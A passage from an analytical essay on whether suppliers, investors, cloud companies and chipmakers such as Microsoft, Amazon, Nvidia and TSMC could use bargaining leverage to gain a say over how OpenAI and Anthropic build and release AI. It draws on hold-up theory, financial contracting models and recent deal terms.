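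Such a refusal is hard to sustain. With only one supplier left, the developer would pay up to 80 for a second, and either of the two refusing suppliers could take that money by agreeing to sell. The more harm a boycott does, the more its target will pay to end it. If the suppliers want safer AI, each would also prefer that the other two refuse, because everyone would benefit from the safer model but only those who refused would lose the sale.

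Suppliers that expect to deal with each other for years may cooperate more reliably, since they can later punish any that defect. Davis and Cobb note that firms in highly concentrated industries can coordinate implicitly. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory would presumably find coordination easier than a few dozen cloud companies would.

An explicit agreement would often be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar ban. In September 1983 about 100 lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, DC, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The criminal courts could barely function without them, and the city gave in within about two weeks. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal, although the lawyers argued that better pay would give the poor a better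 defence.

Safety is not a reliable legal defence for a joint refusal to supply, either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap work could endanger the public. In 1982 the court did protect a civil-rights boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi, but its organisers were customers demanding racial equality. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would struggle to present themselves that way, because they compete with the developers they supply. A company can usually decide on its own not to sell to someone, so a refusal by one supplier is much safer legally than a joint one, but it achieves little when other suppliers can step in.

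A government can solve much of this problem by imposing one rule on every supplier under its jurisdiction, such as an export control at a chokepoint. No supplier can then lawfully profit by abandoning the joint effort, or lose business to a domestic rival that never joined it. Governments can also allow suppliers to coordinate. In 2020 the United States used the Defense Production Act to give medical suppliers some protection from competition law so that they could work together during the pandemic. A government also does not need a developer's payments to survive, although it may want the developer's models.

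An official with the power to refuse something cannot demand whatever they like in return for approving it. Emerson describes a university dean who can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. Similarly, a court might let a local authority refuse a data centre because the grid is full, but stop it from using the permit to win a say over how the owner trains its models. Governments also have to coordinate with each other when a developer can build abroad.

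### The hold-up problem

Bargaining power can shift once one side has invested. In *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) called one such shift the "fundamental transformation", in which a buyer with many possible suppliers before a deal may have only one realistic supplier afterwards. UBS quotes the economist Oliver Hart's example of a coal mine that wants a power plant nearby. Many power companies could build one, but once one has, the mine and the plant have to deal mainly with each other.

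Klein, Crawford and Alchian analyzed the problem of hold-up in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). One party makes an investment that is worth much less to anyone else, and the other party then demands better terms. The amount at risk is the difference between what the investment earns with this partner and what it would earn with the next best one.

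The cloud provider in the earlier example could earn 50 elsewhere. If it instead builds a data centre around one developer's choice of chips, cooling and networking, other customers might pay only 10 for it. If the developer then reopens the deal, the surplus is 100 − 20 − 10 = 70, and Nash's rule gives the developer 55 and the provider 45. The provider would have earned more by not building. A provider that expects this will ask for protection before it starts. The merchants who lent to James I in 1617 faced an extreme version of the problem, since the king already had their money.

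Klein and colleagues discuss contracts, joint ownership and mergers as forms of protection. A compute commitment is protection by contract, and it works only while the developer can pay.

A contract that protects one side may leave the other exposed. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, which reassured Fisher that it could invest in equipment for General Motors' cars. Demand for closed cars grew quickly. In the account that Klein and colleagues made famous, Fisher took advantage of the contract to charge too much and refused to build its plants near General Motors' own, until General Motors bought the whole company in 1926. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein, 1988) later used the case again to illustrate hold-up. The economist Ronald Coase disputed the story, pointing out that General Motors had owned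 60 per cent of Fisher since 1919 and that Fisher did build plants nearby. His criticism doesn't refute the logic of hold-up, but it suggests that Fisher Body, the most famous example, may not be a real case of it.

Developers make specialised investments too. If a developer's engineers have spent years fitting its software to one company's chips, that company can raise its price by almost as much as switching would cost the developer. But a supplier of data centres usually has most leverage before it builds, so it should ask then if it wants a lasting say over how the developer releases its models. Political scientists call an investor's loss of leverage once it has built the obsolescing bargain.

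### When the supplier needs the developer

A supplier that has built for one AI developer needs that developer's payments, especially if it borrowed to build, as some of OpenAI's suppliers have. It could still cut the developer off, but it might then default on its loans. Davis and Cobb mention growing too big to fail as one way an organisation can gain power over those it depends on, and a developer with large enough compute commitments may have become too big to fail without trying.

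Emerson called the average of two parties' dependence on each other the cohesion of their relationship. On a scale from 0 to 10, two firms might have dependence scores of 9 and 8, and another two might have scores of 2 and 1. In both pairs, the less dependent firm has a power advantage of 1. But a break would severely harm both firms in the first pair and only inconvenience those in the second, so even the stronger firm in the first pair would hesitate to threaten one.

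Gulati and Sytch (2007) surveyed the purchasing relationships of two large American carmakers. The carmakers did worse where the supplier needed them more than they needed the supplier, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Where the carmaker was the more dependent side, it made no clear difference to the carmaker's results. The carmakers did better where both sides depended heavily on each other, partly because they worked together more closely and exchanged better information.

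Piskorski and Casciaro reached a compatible result from the profit rates of American industries between 1977 and 1992. When two parties depend heavily on each other, an imbalance of power can make them trade less, because the weaker side resents the terms. The total gains from trade may then shrink so much that the stronger side, despite its larger share, would have been better off with equal power.

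The two studies suggest that a supplier and a developer with a lot to lose will tend to avoid open threats and settle things privately, though neither study concerned control over a customer's products. The supplier may hear about the developer's plans early enough to object, but the developer could still ignore the objection.

A seat on the developer's board would be closer to shared control. Davis and Cobb describe offering a seat as a way for an organisation to win over someone it depends on, "trading sovereignty for support". But by the 1990s large American companies rarely shared directors with their main suppliers or their banks. Executives disliked the idea because directors owe loyalty to the company on whose board they sit. A cloud executive on a developer's board could not lawfully put the cloud company's interests first, and the ban on competitors sharing directors might rule out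 the appointment.

### A checklist for leverage

To judge whether a particular counterparty could win a concession from a developer, it helps to ask the following.

1. Importance: how much of the developer's work would stop without this input, and how soon?
2. Scarcity: who else could supply it on the same scale, and do they have any to spare?
3. Bearable cost of refusal: how long could the counterparty go without this developer's payments?
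4. Coordination: would other suppliers have to refuse as well, could they lawfully agree to do so, and what would each gain by breaking ranks?
5. Credible threat: do the law and the contract allow the counterparty to refuse, and would the developer believe that it was willing to?

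## Investors and cloud providers: what their money and computers have bought

Investors sometimes get control of a firm as well as a share of its profits. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) gave an influential explanation of when this happens. In its model, an entrepreneur with no money seeks funds from a wealthy investor who cares only about money. The entrepreneur also cares about other things, such as seeing an idea through. No contract can list what the firm should do in every future situation, so the two agree in advance on who will decide.

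*Financial Contracting*, a set of university lecture notes by Goldstein, works through a simplified version in which the firm must later choose between expanding and holding back. The entrepreneur always wants to expand and the investor never does. Expanding creates more total value than holding back when business is good, but less when business is bad. These illustrative numbers fit that description.

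| Situation and choice | Money for the investor | Private benefit to the entrepreneur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good times, expand | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Good times, hold back | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Bad times, expand | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Bad times, hold back | 70 | 10 | 80 |

Suppose the project costs 70 and good and bad times are equally likely. If the entrepreneur decides everything, the investor gets 80 in good times. In bad times, the entrepreneur can threaten to expand and agree to hold back only if the investor gives up 50 of the 70, which leaves the investor 20. The investor therefore expects (80 + 20) ÷ 2 = 50 and refuses to put in 70.

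If the investor decides everything, it expects (100 + 70) ÷ 2 = 85. The project gets its funding, and competition among investors lets the entrepreneur collect the spare 15 at the start. But the firm never expands, which wastes 30 in good times. The entrepreneur would have to pay the investor 20 to permit expansion, but has only 15.

Both problems disappear if the entrepreneur decides in good times and the investor decides in bad times. The investor then expects (80 + 70) ÷ 2 = 75, which covers the 70, and the firm makes the better choice each time. Ordinary debt works similarly, because lenders can take over a firm that fails to pay. A later comment on the paper, also called *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that the result holds only under an additional condition.

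Whether the entrepreneur gives up control depends heavily on how much money the firm needs. If the project cost 45 instead of 70, the investor could leave the entrepreneur in charge throughout and still break even, so the entrepreneur would have no reason to give up any control.

In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found much the same pattern in American venture capital. Venture capitalists often took full control of companies that did badly and gave up most of their rights in companies that did very well. They also divided control into many separate rights, such as board seats and vetoes, whereas the model has a single control right.

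AI developers partly fit the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both needed far more money than their founders had, and both profess a mission that can conflict with profit. But the investor in the model takes control to protect its money. If it took over a struggling AI developer, it would probably cancel expensive training runs and push harder to sell existing models, and it might cut safety research. Cloud companies also differ from this investor because they want models to sell and customers for their computers, which a developer can offer them instead of control.

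### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take outside investment but capped investors' returns, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. That July Microsoft invested $1 billion and the two companies began a partnership that Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) calls one of the most consequential in the industry. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology. By April 2026 it had invested $13 billion (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026).

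Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models was valuable, but it did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, would decide when OpenAI had built AGI. Although OpenAI was short of money and had few alternatives in 2019, it gave Microsoft mainly commercial rights in return for funding.

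Microsoft and OpenAI shared one body that could have provided a say over AI, a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them. But in 2022 Microsoft, the outside investor, tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval, as it later confirmed to the New York Times.

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft heard only shortly before the public did. By Monday morning Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft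 had promised jobs for all OpenAI employees.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and two new directors joined the one who stayed.

Most of the pressure came from the staff, because OpenAI could hardly operate without them. Microsoft made their threat to leave more credible by offering them all jobs. It could risk this because its licence let it keep using OpenAI's existing models. Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, much of which was to come as cloud computing. Microsoft could therefore have put more pressure on OpenAI by withholding the rest, although it never publicly threatened to.

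The employees had their own reasons to want Altman back. Many expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his firing put that sale at risk. They might have brought him back without Microsoft, but his return is still the clearest case of an investor's position affecting who runs a frontier AI developer.

The affair did not give Microsoft lasting control of OpenAI. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but did not control the company. The affair also weakened an existing check on OpenAI's management, because the directors who lost their seats owed their duty to the company's mission.

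### The deals of 2025 and 2026

Investors next used money to press OpenAI to become a more conventional company without a cap on their returns. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. A $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank in 2025 could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

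OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, which gave Microsoft leverage just as its hold on OpenAI's computing was weakening. In January 2025 the companies had replaced their exclusive cloud arrangement with a right of first refusal, which gave Microsoft the first chance to supply any new capacity OpenAI needed.

In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns. Microsoft (2025) announced that it supported the change and would hold about 27 per cent of the company, worth approximately $135 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the change. Investors had used their leverage to remove the cap on returns, but Microsoft's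 stake did not give it control of the board.

Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced another set of terms in April 2026, in almost identical words. The table shows each of Microsoft's main rights under the two deals. The 20 per cent figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information.

| Microsoft's position | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
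|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying OpenAI's computers | Right of first refusal | No right of first refusal, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud | "Primary cloud partner" |
| Hosting OpenAI's products | Largely exclusive | Exclusive until AGI for most access by other firms' software; other products could run on any cloud | OpenAI may use any cloud, but products normally reach Azure first |
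| Licence to models and products | Exclusive, excluding AGI | Exclusive until AGI, and extended to 2032 with AGI included | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Money from OpenAI | A share of its revenue | The same share until AGI | The same percentage to 2030, up to a total cap |
| Money to OpenAI | 20 per cent of revenue from selling its models on Azure | No change announced | None |
| Deciding when AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | No longer affects the licence or the revenue share |

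Almost everything in the table is a commercial privilege rather than a share of control. Even the expert panel, whose outside members would have ruled on whether OpenAI had built AGI, would have settled only how long Microsoft kept certain rights and payments. It could not have stopped OpenAI from training or releasing the system. The panel protected Microsoft from the risk that OpenAI's board might declare AGI early to escape the contract.

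A less noticed term in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI came closer to giving it a say over AI. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that OpenAI was "now able to release open weight models" if they met certain capability criteria. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The word "now" suggests that the earlier contract had restricted what OpenAI could publish. That would have limited how OpenAI released its AI, though Microsoft probably wanted to protect the value of its exclusive licence.

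The contract also restricted Microsoft, which could not pursue AGI on its own or with other partners until October 2025. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would face limits on computing power, which the companies set well above the size of the leading systems of the time. OpenAI therefore had a contractual say over its investor's AI research, even though it needed Microsoft's money.

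Amazon disrupted this arrangement within months. In February 2026 it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. OpenAI in turn planned to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium capacity. Microsoft worried that selling OpenAI's products through Amazon might break the Azure contract, but it took no legal action. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves over the following weeks.

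Foley argues that in the April deal Microsoft mostly approved what was already happening, since OpenAI had agreements with both Amazon and Google by then. Bargaining theory predicts this outcome when a customer finds a second supplier that can meet its needs. Microsoft's exclusive rights were worth most while OpenAI had no alternative supplier, and suing to enforce them could have damaged a company in which Microsoft held a very large stake.

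The deal also benefited Microsoft. It stopped paying OpenAI a share of its Azure sales, and OpenAI could no longer end its own payments by reaching AGI. Microsoft had also found other models to sell, including Anthropic's. Wes Miller, an analyst at Foley's firm, thought the deal might ease regulators' worries about customers being locked in to Microsoft. After nearly seven years, Microsoft's investment had brought it large paper gains and a long licence, but no announced right to veto what OpenAI builds or releases.

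### Anthropic's shareholders without votes

Anthropic took money from several of the same companies and formally gave them even less control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the company's shares began trading, describes the structure as "novel" and sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
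|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, with a single share | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
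| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the trust fills the other four, though one of these requires a further approval. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that the founders' 50.1 per cent of the vote therefore lets them choose three directors whatever the other shareholders want, but not the whole board. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders lose their 50.1 per cent once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

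The trust is the part of this structure that most resembles shared control. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic and appoint their own successors. In October 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Because the trust can replace most of Anthropic's directors, it could change almost any decision about the company's models.

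But Anthropic's founders created the trust themselves, so it is poor evidence that outsiders can win control by withholding something. Mowshowitz also notes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees back them. He expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

Investors had a little more say in Anthropic before it went public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes how holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors. Under an earlier charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61 per cent of the board. The list of decisions was in an unpublished agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covered anything about AI. By the time of the public offering, the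 seat was no longer reserved for investors, and the founders' majority decided who filled it.

Competition among investors largely explains why the partners accepted these terms. In the autumn of 2023 Amazon committed up to $4 billion to Anthropic, and about a month later Google committed up to $2 billion. Neither got a board seat. An investor that insisted on one would have risked losing the deal to a rival that did not. Similarly, the entrepreneur in Goldstein's version of the model has all the bargaining power because there are many investors.

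By November 2026 Anthropic had even less reason to compromise. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Public investors bought shares too, although Anthropic had warned that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. When the offering closed, the underwriters had taken every extra share available to them (Anthropic, 2026). In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) similarly argued from Anthropic's growth that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

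The partners paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for shares with votes. Class A shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so those votes gave the public hardly any control. The equal price therefore does not necessarily mean that the partners cared little about control.

Competition law may have made investors willing to accept shares without votes. Regulators would look harder at Google if it could choose the directors of a company that competes with its Gemini models. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Microsoft also took non-voting shares when it rescued Apple, then a competitor, in 1997. The non-voting Class N shares generally become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so the restriction applies mainly while companies like Google and Amazon own them.

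Anthropic's structure is also not very unusual among technology companies. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. Founders can often keep control if investors want to back them, whether or not their firms make AI.

### Influence through loans, milestones and sales

Suppliers and investors may not need votes to influence a developer. They can attach conditions to future money, demand collateral for loans or control a route to customers. Anthropic's prospectus describes several such arrangements, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets them out in detail.

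Google agreed in March 2026 to provide up to $20 billion on top of a $10 billion share purchase. Anthropic could draw the additional money only if it met revenue targets and certain conditions in its contracts with other computing suppliers. Amazon offered another $15 billion in $5 billion instalments, each tied to a computing capacity milestone. AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and began using AMD's chips.

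These terms could affect Anthropic's decisions. If it were about to miss a revenue target and lose billions of dollars, it would have a reason to release a model sooner, or to set aside a safety measure that customers disliked, even if its suppliers never asked it to. Every disclosed milestone concerns revenue, contracts or computing capacity, not how Anthropic tests its models, so the suppliers' influence is more likely to speed up releases than to restrain them.

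Much of the conditional money also became unconditional in November. Google's $10 billion purchase in the private sale halved what Anthropic could still request from it, and AMD's $2.5 billion purchase counted towards the amount it had promised. About $27.5 billion of conditional money remained from Google, Amazon and AMD. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public and private sales, so a threat to withhold an instalment would now put little pressure on it.

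Credit can give a supplier stronger rights, at least when a borrower is in trouble. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the prospectus warns of possible conflicts of interest in that loan. Broadcom supplies the equipment, can lend Anthropic the money to rent it, and has contractual rights if Anthropic doesn't pay the rent. As in Aghion and Bolton's model, such rights matter most when the developer does badly. They would give Broadcom a claim to money or machines rather than a say over models.

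Amazon has an unusual right to recover some old interest-free loans to Anthropic by withholding payments it owes under their commercial agreements. It is unlikely to want to use this right. Lichtenberg calculates that Amazon's unconverted notes would be worth roughly $128 billion as shares at the offering price, far more than the $6.2 billion of loans listed as outstanding in the October prospectus.

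Control over sales may be the partners' strongest source of informal influence. Customers who bought Claude through cloud marketplaces provided about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee and can see much of Anthropic's pricing. A cloud company that objected to a new model could decline to offer it or promote a competitor's model instead. Large customers could move to another cloud, but switching takes time, and some would choose a different model instead.

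Such a threat might never become public. Nobody outside the companies knows whether Amazon or Google has asked Anthropic to change a release. A 2025 US Federal Trade Commission staff report on Microsoft, Amazon and Google found that their partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic gave them some rights to be consulted and access to sensitive technical and business information. But Zinner cautions that contractual rights do not show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

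### What the partners stand to lose

The partners have less power to threaten developers than their size suggests, because several would lose a lot if the developers failed. In November 2025 the Financial Times counted about $96 billion of debt connected to OpenAI among its partners and their financiers. SoftBank, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion to invest in OpenAI or help build its data centres. The investment firm Blue Owl and the data-centre builder Crusoe relied on deals with OpenAI to repay about $28 billion. The total also included $38 billion that banks were still discussing lending to Oracle and the data-centre developer Vantage to build more sites.

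OpenAI itself had borrowed very little. Its partners had taken on the debt, expecting OpenAI to pay them for computing, so a partner that stopped serving OpenAI would need another tenant for a very large data centre.

Several lenders find it hard to act together, so they may be in a weaker position to make demands than they seem. Goldstein's notes describe a model by Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein in which two creditors hold claims on different assets that are worth more together. A borrower that can pay but refuses has to satisfy both creditors, so they recover more than a single creditor would. If the borrower cannot pay, however, an outside buyer for the assets also has to bargain with both creditors and is more likely to walk away. Lenders to half a dozen OpenAI data centres could therefore drive a hard bargain with a company that can pay, but still lose heavily in a collapse, when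 they would most want to avoid a fight.

Even cloud companies with little debt are at risk if AI firms can't pay for what they have ordered. Microsoft disclosed that its backlog of cloud orders had reached $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, with OpenAI accounting for 45 per cent of it, or about $281 billion. Some investors worried about whether OpenAI could pay. Microsoft made a profit of roughly $100 billion in its 2025 financial year and could survive losing those orders. Oracle, which reportedly has a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, would find such a loss harder to survive because it is much smaller and has far more debt for its size.

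Amazon and Google both have contracts with Anthropic and shares in it to protect. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and about $121 billion with Google over a little more than seven years, however much computing it uses. Amazon's 14.6 per cent stake was worth about $161 billion at the offering price, and Google's 13.4 per cent stake about $147 billion. Between January and September 2026, Amazon's private holdings gained $62.9 billion, and Lichtenberg attributes most of that to Anthropic.

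If Amazon cut off some of Anthropic's computers to win a veto over its models, and Anthropic's share price fell by 20 per cent, Amazon would lose about $32 billion on its stake. That is nearly three years of Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon. Amazon would also lose fees from selling Claude and might face a lawsuit. Google would lose almost as much on its own stake, though some of Anthropic's customers might switch to Gemini.

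Partners can reduce this exposure by working with more than one developer. In late 2025, Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia committed $10 billion, Fortune reported, when both already had large interests in OpenAI. David Berry, another analyst at Foley's firm, sees Microsoft's work with Anthropic as part of an effort to depend less on OpenAI. A cloud company with several developers as customers can more easily refuse one of them. But the developers have also been using more cloud companies, and Microsoft lost its exclusive rights because of OpenAI's move to Amazon, before it had used them to ask for a say over OpenAI's models.

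## Chipmakers and the semiconductor supply chain

A developer that falls out with Microsoft can rent from Amazon or Google, but most of the machines there contain chips from the same foundry. The companies that control the chokepoints in the AI chip supply chain face much less competition than the cloud providers do. If bargaining power depended only on scarcity, they could demand more from AI developers than anyone else.

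Political scientists have mostly studied chokepoints as tools of governments. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that large economic networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. Most international banks, for example, exchange payment instructions through SWIFT, a company based in Belgium. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic to learn about its rivals (the "panopticon effect") and can cut a rival off (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by its result, a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

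To cut off another country, a state needs both legal authority and domestic institutions that can give the order. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies could use SWIFT both to get information and to cut countries off, as long as they agreed. In 2012 European Union law forced SWIFT to disconnect many Iranian banks, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, though sanctions on its oil had also hurt. The United States could get information from internet companies on its soil, but it had no institutions for making them cut off another country.

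SWIFT cut off Iranian banks because governments required it to, and it had no demands of its own. To do more than carry out a government's orders, a chip company would have to single out an AI developer and be able to afford the lost business.

### ASML, TSMC and the memory makers

ASML has the most complete monopoly and the least contact with AI developers. It sells a few dozen extreme-ultraviolet machines a year, nearly all to five manufacturers: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron. It delivered its first test machines in 2006, but manufacturers did not use the technology for mass production until about 2019. A new competitor could learn from ASML's example but would probably still need many years to catch up.

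To put pressure on OpenAI, ASML would have to stop selling to TSMC, which would also delay chips for phones, cars and OpenAI's competitors. The effect would be slow because TSMC could keep using the machines it already has. ASML could act faster by withdrawing maintenance, and news reports in 2024 described a way for it to disable the machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. But it could not limit the disruption to chips meant for one AI developer.

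ASML's customers have depended on it without seeking control. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung helped pay for its research and together bought 23 per cent of the company, mainly to get its machines sooner. Their shares normally carried no votes, like the shares Anthropic's partners hold in Anthropic.

TSMC can refuse to make a particular designer's chips, and it has done so when ordered to. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019. In 2020 the US government barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips, yet TSMC's revenue in dollars rose by 31 per cent that year because other customers wanted the capacity. With advanced wafers scarce again in 2026, TSMC could presumably replace the revenue from one AI customer too. That customer would struggle to replace TSMC, because new plants take years to build. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in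 May 2020 and didn't begin volume production there until late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips.

TSMC also has a commercial reason to keep capacity tight. Cahn's *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, an investor's essay written when the H100 was Nvidia's main AI chip, predicted that TSMC would build less than Nvidia wanted, because idle factories would cost TSMC money while a shortage would mainly hurt Nvidia. The shortages since then fit the prediction. Cahn thought that TSMC had "all the leverage", but the two companies were competing over profit and risk, not over how the chips were used.

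A foundry also has trouble telling where its chips go. TSMC sells to designers such as Nvidia, whose chips go into servers that cloud companies buy and developers rent. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, four years after the law barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the chip for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied dealing with Huawei. It would be even harder for TSMC to keep its chips from OpenAI, which can rent them from almost anyone with a data centre.

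The makers of high-bandwidth memory have more competition, but switching between them takes time because each product has to work with a particular accelerator. Samsung announced a new version in February 2024 and reportedly passed Nvidia's tests for it only in September 2025. If SK Hynix alone refused to supply a customer, that customer would face a difficult year or so, and Samsung and Micron would gain that business. A joint refusal would carry obvious legal risks, since Samsung and Hynix both pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing memory prices.

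Memory makers normally sell to chip designers too. But in October 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix signed preliminary agreements to supply OpenAI's data-centre programme, which gave them a more direct relationship with a developer. They could make demands in such a deal, but while memory is scarce, the easiest one to make is for a higher price.

### Nvidia and its customers' own chips

Nvidia is much closer to AI developers in the supply chain, and it can decide which buyers get its newest chips first. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It kept about 75 cents of each dollar after paying the direct cost of its products, so it could survive losing one customer for a while.

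How much a chipmaker would lose by refusing to supply an AI developer depends on whether other buyers want the chips. If one developer's machines accounted for a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre sales and nobody else wanted the chips, refusing that developer would cost Nvidia about $10.8 billion in revenue and $8 billion in gross profit each quarter. If others bought them at the same price, Nvidia would lose almost nothing at first, but it would give up the developer's orders for years to come. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments alone at roughly $800 billion, part of which will reach chipmakers through the cloud companies.

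Nvidia has also committed to spend $390 billion with its own suppliers, up recently from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If Nvidia refused to sell chips to AI firms while demand was falling, it could end up paying for parts it couldn't sell.

Nvidia benefits from having many customers because it then depends less on any one of them. Cahn says it directed scarce chips to newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave, partly to compete with its biggest buyers. In the latest quarter, it sold $47.5 billion of data-centre products to buyers other than the largest cloud companies, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. But with more cloud companies buying Nvidia's chips, a developer that Nvidia refuses to supply has more places to rent them, so cutting that developer off effectively would require the cooperation of dozens of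 cloud companies.

OpenAI has meanwhile been looking for other suppliers. The table shows its main chip deals from September 2025 to January 2026, as described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*.

| Chip company | Announced capacity | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts | A letter of intent, with up to $100 billion of investment as OpenAI reached milestones (later changed) |
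| AMD | 6 gigawatts | OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as it installs the chips |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | Accelerators that OpenAI designs itself |
| Cerebras | 0.75 gigawatts through 2028 | A $10 billion contract for chips that run finished models quickly |

The AMD deal is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument for shared control were right. AMD wanted to take business from Nvidia, so it offered its customer a stake of roughly 10% in AMD.

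Most of this capacity did not exist when the companies announced it. OpenAI also started late, since Google began developing its own AI chips in 2013 and Amazon released its first in 2018. Tom's Hardware considers Nvidia hardest to replace for large training runs, because developers have built so much on CUDA, its programming software. Developers can more easily move the work of running finished models to other chips. Amazon claims that its Trainium chips cost 30 to 40 per cent less than Nvidia's for some work. Nvidia therefore probably has a few more years of leverage over OpenAI, and less leverage over Anthropic, which already uses several kinds of chip. It has almost none over Google.

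A developer that designs its own chip still depends on a foundry to make it, and the foundry may find that developer easier to refuse. Only OpenAI can use a chip it designed for itself. TSMC is expected to make OpenAI's chip, according to news reports, and could then stop production without affecting any other AI company. If it did, OpenAI would need Nvidia or AMD to fill the gap, so OpenAI has good reason to keep them as suppliers.

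### What Nvidia's investments give it

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

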